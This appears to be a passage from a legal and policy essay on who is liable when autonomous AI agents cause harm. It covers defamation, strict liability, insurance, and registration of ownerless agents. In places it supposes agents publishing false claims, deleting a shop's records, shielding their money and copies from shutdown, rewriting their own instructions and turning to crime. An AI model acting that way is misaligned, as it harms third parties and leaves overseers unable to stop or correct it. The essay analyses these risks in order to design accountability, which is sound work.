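What a defamation claimant must prove about the operator's state of mind depends on the country and on who the claimant is. English law traditionally does not require bad intent. In *Hulton v Jones* (1910), a newspaper had to pay damages over a comic sketch about an invented man named Artemus Jones, because a real barrister had the same name. Claimants in England must now also show serious harm. An American private citizen generally has to prove at least negligence, and an operator's failure ever to read what an agent publishes about named people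 would be good evidence of negligence.

A public figure in the United States has to meet a much higher standard and prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The Supreme Court has held that recklessness requires that the publisher actually had serious doubts about the statement. Oddly, an operator who never reads the agent's drafts may therefore escape liability, because he has no doubts about them, while one who reads a draft, doubts it and publishes it anyway may be liable. But courts also count deliberate avoidance of the truth as evidence of recklessness, and an instruction like "dont ask me" could qualify. A maintainer of a famous project might well count as a public figure in a dispute about that project.

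In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered whose state of mind counts when a program acts unattended. After a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange, trading software had sold one currency for another at about 250 times the market price. The court looked at what the programmer knew and intended when writing the software. This was a contract case about a program with fixed rules, and a language model is much less predictable. By analogy, though, a court might look at what the operator knew when launching the agent and writing its instructions, and at what they learned later.

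In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a radio host had been accused of embezzlement. The judge found, among other things, that OpenAI had warned users about errors, that the journalist hadn't believed the claim, and that the host had suffered no loss. The operator of an agent that publishes a blog would have a weaker defense, because strangers read the posts without such warnings and may well believe them.

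Some hurtful posts aren't defamatory. A charge of "gatekeeping" is probably an opinion, which American law protects, but "she sells machine translations as her own" is a claim of fact. Once the translator has shown the operator that the claim is false, the operator can no longer use not having looked as an excuse. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, another standard summary of American law, people are liable if they intentionally and unreasonably leave up defamatory material that they know is on property they control. How far this applies online is unsettled, but an operator would be unwise to rely on that uncertainty.

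### Whether careful operators should pay too

Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. American courts apply it to a few activities, such as blasting. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* limits it to uncommon activities that create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Agents are becoming common, and they mostly damage finances and reputations, so a legislature would probably have to change the law to make their operators strictly liable.

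New EU product liability rules are due to extend strict liability to makers of defective software from 9 December 2026. The rules cover injuries, damaged property and some lost data, but exempt free, open-source software supplied outside a business. They apply to manufacturers, not to people who merely use a product. They also wouldn't cover the loss of the shop's order records, because they exclude data used for professional purposes.

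The argument for going further starts from the fact that careful operators can still cause harm. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to third parties. If the hobbyist adopts both worthwhile precautions, the daily check and the hold on deletions, the risk is still 0.01% a day. With 10,000 equally careful operators, about one victim a day loses $20,000, and none of them can recover anything in negligence, because nobody was careless. Yet it was the operators, not the victims, who chose the risk and enjoy the benefits. Pearson cites the legal scholar David Vladeck, who warned more than a decade ago that some accidents with autonomous machines can't fairly be blamed on human error.

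Opponents reply that strict liability would deter harmless experiments. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), published in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, makes a broader objection, arguing that two of Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy. One of those bills allows suits over a developer's failure to take reasonable care, among other grounds, so the objection isn't limited to strict liability.

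Whether such deterrence is good depends on who benefits from the experiment. The two precautions cost the hobbyist $6 a day, and the remaining risk adds $2. If the agent is worth $7 a day to the hobbyist, running it makes sense under negligence, where the hobbyist pays only the $6, but not under strict liability, where the hobbyist pays the full $8. If nobody else benefits, strict liability rightly stops the experiment, because it costs more than it is worth. But if the agent also fixes bugs that save other people $5 a day, the total benefit is $12, and stopping it is a waste. Strict liability would still deter the hobbyist, who can't easily charge those people for the fixes.

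A truly harmless experiment has almost no expected cost under either rule. Its operator might still abandon it for fear of one ruinous claim, since few people feel the difference between a 0.01% and a 0.001% chance of losing $20,000. Pearson also objects that strict liability is unfair because, if thousands of people configure their bots identically and one bot does something terrible, luck decides which operator pays. That is true, but without strict liability the loss falls, also by chance, on a stranger who never chose to run an agent.

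The case for strict liability is strongest for unattended acts that can't be undone, because an operator can usually avoid those by making the agent wait until someone is there to supervise it. For other acts, courts could solve much of the problem with a milder rule that presumes the operator was careless unless they show that the agent had an end date, a log and a working way to stop it. A hobbyist could meet that standard cheaply, and victims would no longer have to prove a breach from records they don't have. Compensating the victims of careful operators would still require some form of insurance.

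### Agents without an owner

All these rules require someone to sue, and for an orphaned agent there may be no such person. If the agent can pay for its own server, it also won't stop when somebody's prepaid balance runs out.

Pearson calls an agent "untethered" if nobody can meaningfully trace its actions to a legally accountable person or institution. Its creator may have released it deliberately, died, or set it up through a shell company. Or the agent may have started a chain of sub-agents so long that nobody can connect the last one to a person. Some platforms already offer agents that have no activity logs or off-switch and hold their money in cryptocurrency.

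Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, uses the term "self-sovereign" for agents that pay for their own computing and don't run in any single place where a person could shut them down. Ball thinks frontier systems may already have the necessary abilities and such agents are inevitable. They don't have to be conscious, because almost any long-term goal gives an agent reason to protect its money, passwords and copies. Their main constraint is the cost of computing. Ball expects some to do cheap online work and others to turn to crime, which can pay better.

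Ball has also met people, some of them wealthy, who say they intend to release swarms of these agents, as performance art or because they believe software can't be dangerous. Ball suspects such releases may one day count as crimes, "or at least grave sins".

#### Whether the release is itself a breach

Releasing an agent with no way to stop it would nearly always be careless under Hand's test. Keeping a way to stop it costs almost nothing and may only require storing a password. Without one, the risk continues indefinitely, and expected harm of $20 a day adds up to $73,000 over ten years. A court would probably put the safety of strangers ahead of the releaser's wish to create something nobody controls. The exception would be an agent that can do very little, such as one that can only post the weather to its own page.

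A breach of duty alone doesn't give anyone a claim. Someone who suffers damage must also find out who released the agent, possibly years later, and show that the release caused the damage. The releaser will argue that the agent has since rewritten its own instructions. That should be a poor defence, since an uncontrolled agent can be expected to change, but the evidence may no longer exist.

An operator who dies while an agent is running may have been careless if they made no arrangement for it to stop, such as a lease or a deputy, though the death itself is not a breach of duty. A victim could claim against the estate, but the heirs may have divided it up before the agent does any harm.

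These difficulties are a good reason to prohibit deliberate release rather than wait for lawsuits. Ball opposes a complete ban on self-sovereign agents, arguing that it would shut law-abiding ones out of legitimate work and push them towards crime, much as the War on Drugs made the drug trade worse. But a government could punish the person who releases an agent and still let existing agents earn money lawfully. A legal market for ownerless agents would, however, make releasing one more attractive.

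### Registration, deposits and insurance

Ball wants every agent to have a permanent, unique identifier that links an ordinary agent to a responsible person and marks a self-sovereign one as having no such person. If an ownerless agent committed crimes, legitimate businesses could refuse to deal with it and the authorities could freeze its assets. People could still speak anonymously online, but they could not rent large amounts of computing power anonymously. Ball also considers punishing every ownerless copy of a model for the crimes of some, including copies that had done nothing wrong, to give the AI systems that help build future models a reason to align them well.

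Congress is considering more modest measures. A House bill by Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler would give NIST a year to write standards for identifying agents and who is behind them, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). The standards would be voluntary for most organisations. Hawley's AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to name somebody in the United States who can receive legal papers, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section* describes a public register of these representatives. This would help victims with claims against foreign model developers. A similar register of operators' representatives would let victims serve papers on an operator whose name they don't know.

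Identification doesn't compensate anyone who was harmed, so Pearson examines whether untethered agents should have to hold money that a court could seize. This would change an agent's behaviour only if the agent kept the same identity from the act to the punishment, valued money, and held it where a legal system could reach it. The first condition is the hardest to meet, because an agent can switch models, copy itself or start again under another name. A fine might then fall on an account that the agent has already abandoned.

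Compensation is less speculative because it works regardless of what an agent values. Pearson takes an example from Shruti Rajagopalan, a researcher at George Mason University. Under maritime law, a court can seize and sell a ship to pay the people it harmed, even if the owner is unknown or bankrupt. Rajagopalan would treat an unregistered agent like a ship without a flag, which any law-abiding company may refuse to serve.

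The obvious place to check registration is the sale of computing power, which every agent needs, but this check misses agents on privately owned hardware and works only if every seller cooperates. Requiring a deposit before registration also creates a problem, because an ownerless agent would first have to earn the money outside the system.

The size of the deposit also matters, because liability deters people only up to the value of what they could lose. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. A $1,000 deposit would cover only 5% of the shop's $20,000 loss, but most hobbyists could not afford to run an agent if the deposit covered all of it. The same problem arises with ordinary operators, since winning a lawsuit against someone with no savings is worth very little.

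Insurance would cover large losses without requiring every operator to have $20,000. On the invented figures, the expected loss is $20 a day for a hobbyist who takes no precautions and $2 for one who makes the daily check and holds deletions. Before the insurer's costs and profit, a ten-day experiment would cost $200 to insure in the first case and $20 in the second. An insurer that priced policies this way would reward precautions and short runs. But insurers have little data on how often private agents cause harm, and being insured may make some operators less careful. Existing home insurance may cover accidental damage but not defamation or financial loss, so an operator should read the policy before relying on it.

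Pearson points out that insurance is much less effective for an agent with no owner. Premiums deter careless behaviour only if they rise after a claim, and an agent that can discard its identity can discard its claims history with it. Pearson thinks financial requirements could make mostly well-behaved agents more cautious but probably wouldn't restrain malicious ones. The requirements might even make agents greedier, or teach them to treat a fine as the price of breaking a rule.

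The most practical of these proposals, from Rajagopalan, applies while the agent still has an owner. It suggests that before an agent may hold a wallet or carry out transactions, the responsible party should show financial backing in proportion to what the agent is allowed to do. A hobbyist could buy a small insurance policy that covers the planned run and continues to pay claims if the agent keeps running afterward. An agent limited to private drafts would need no backing.
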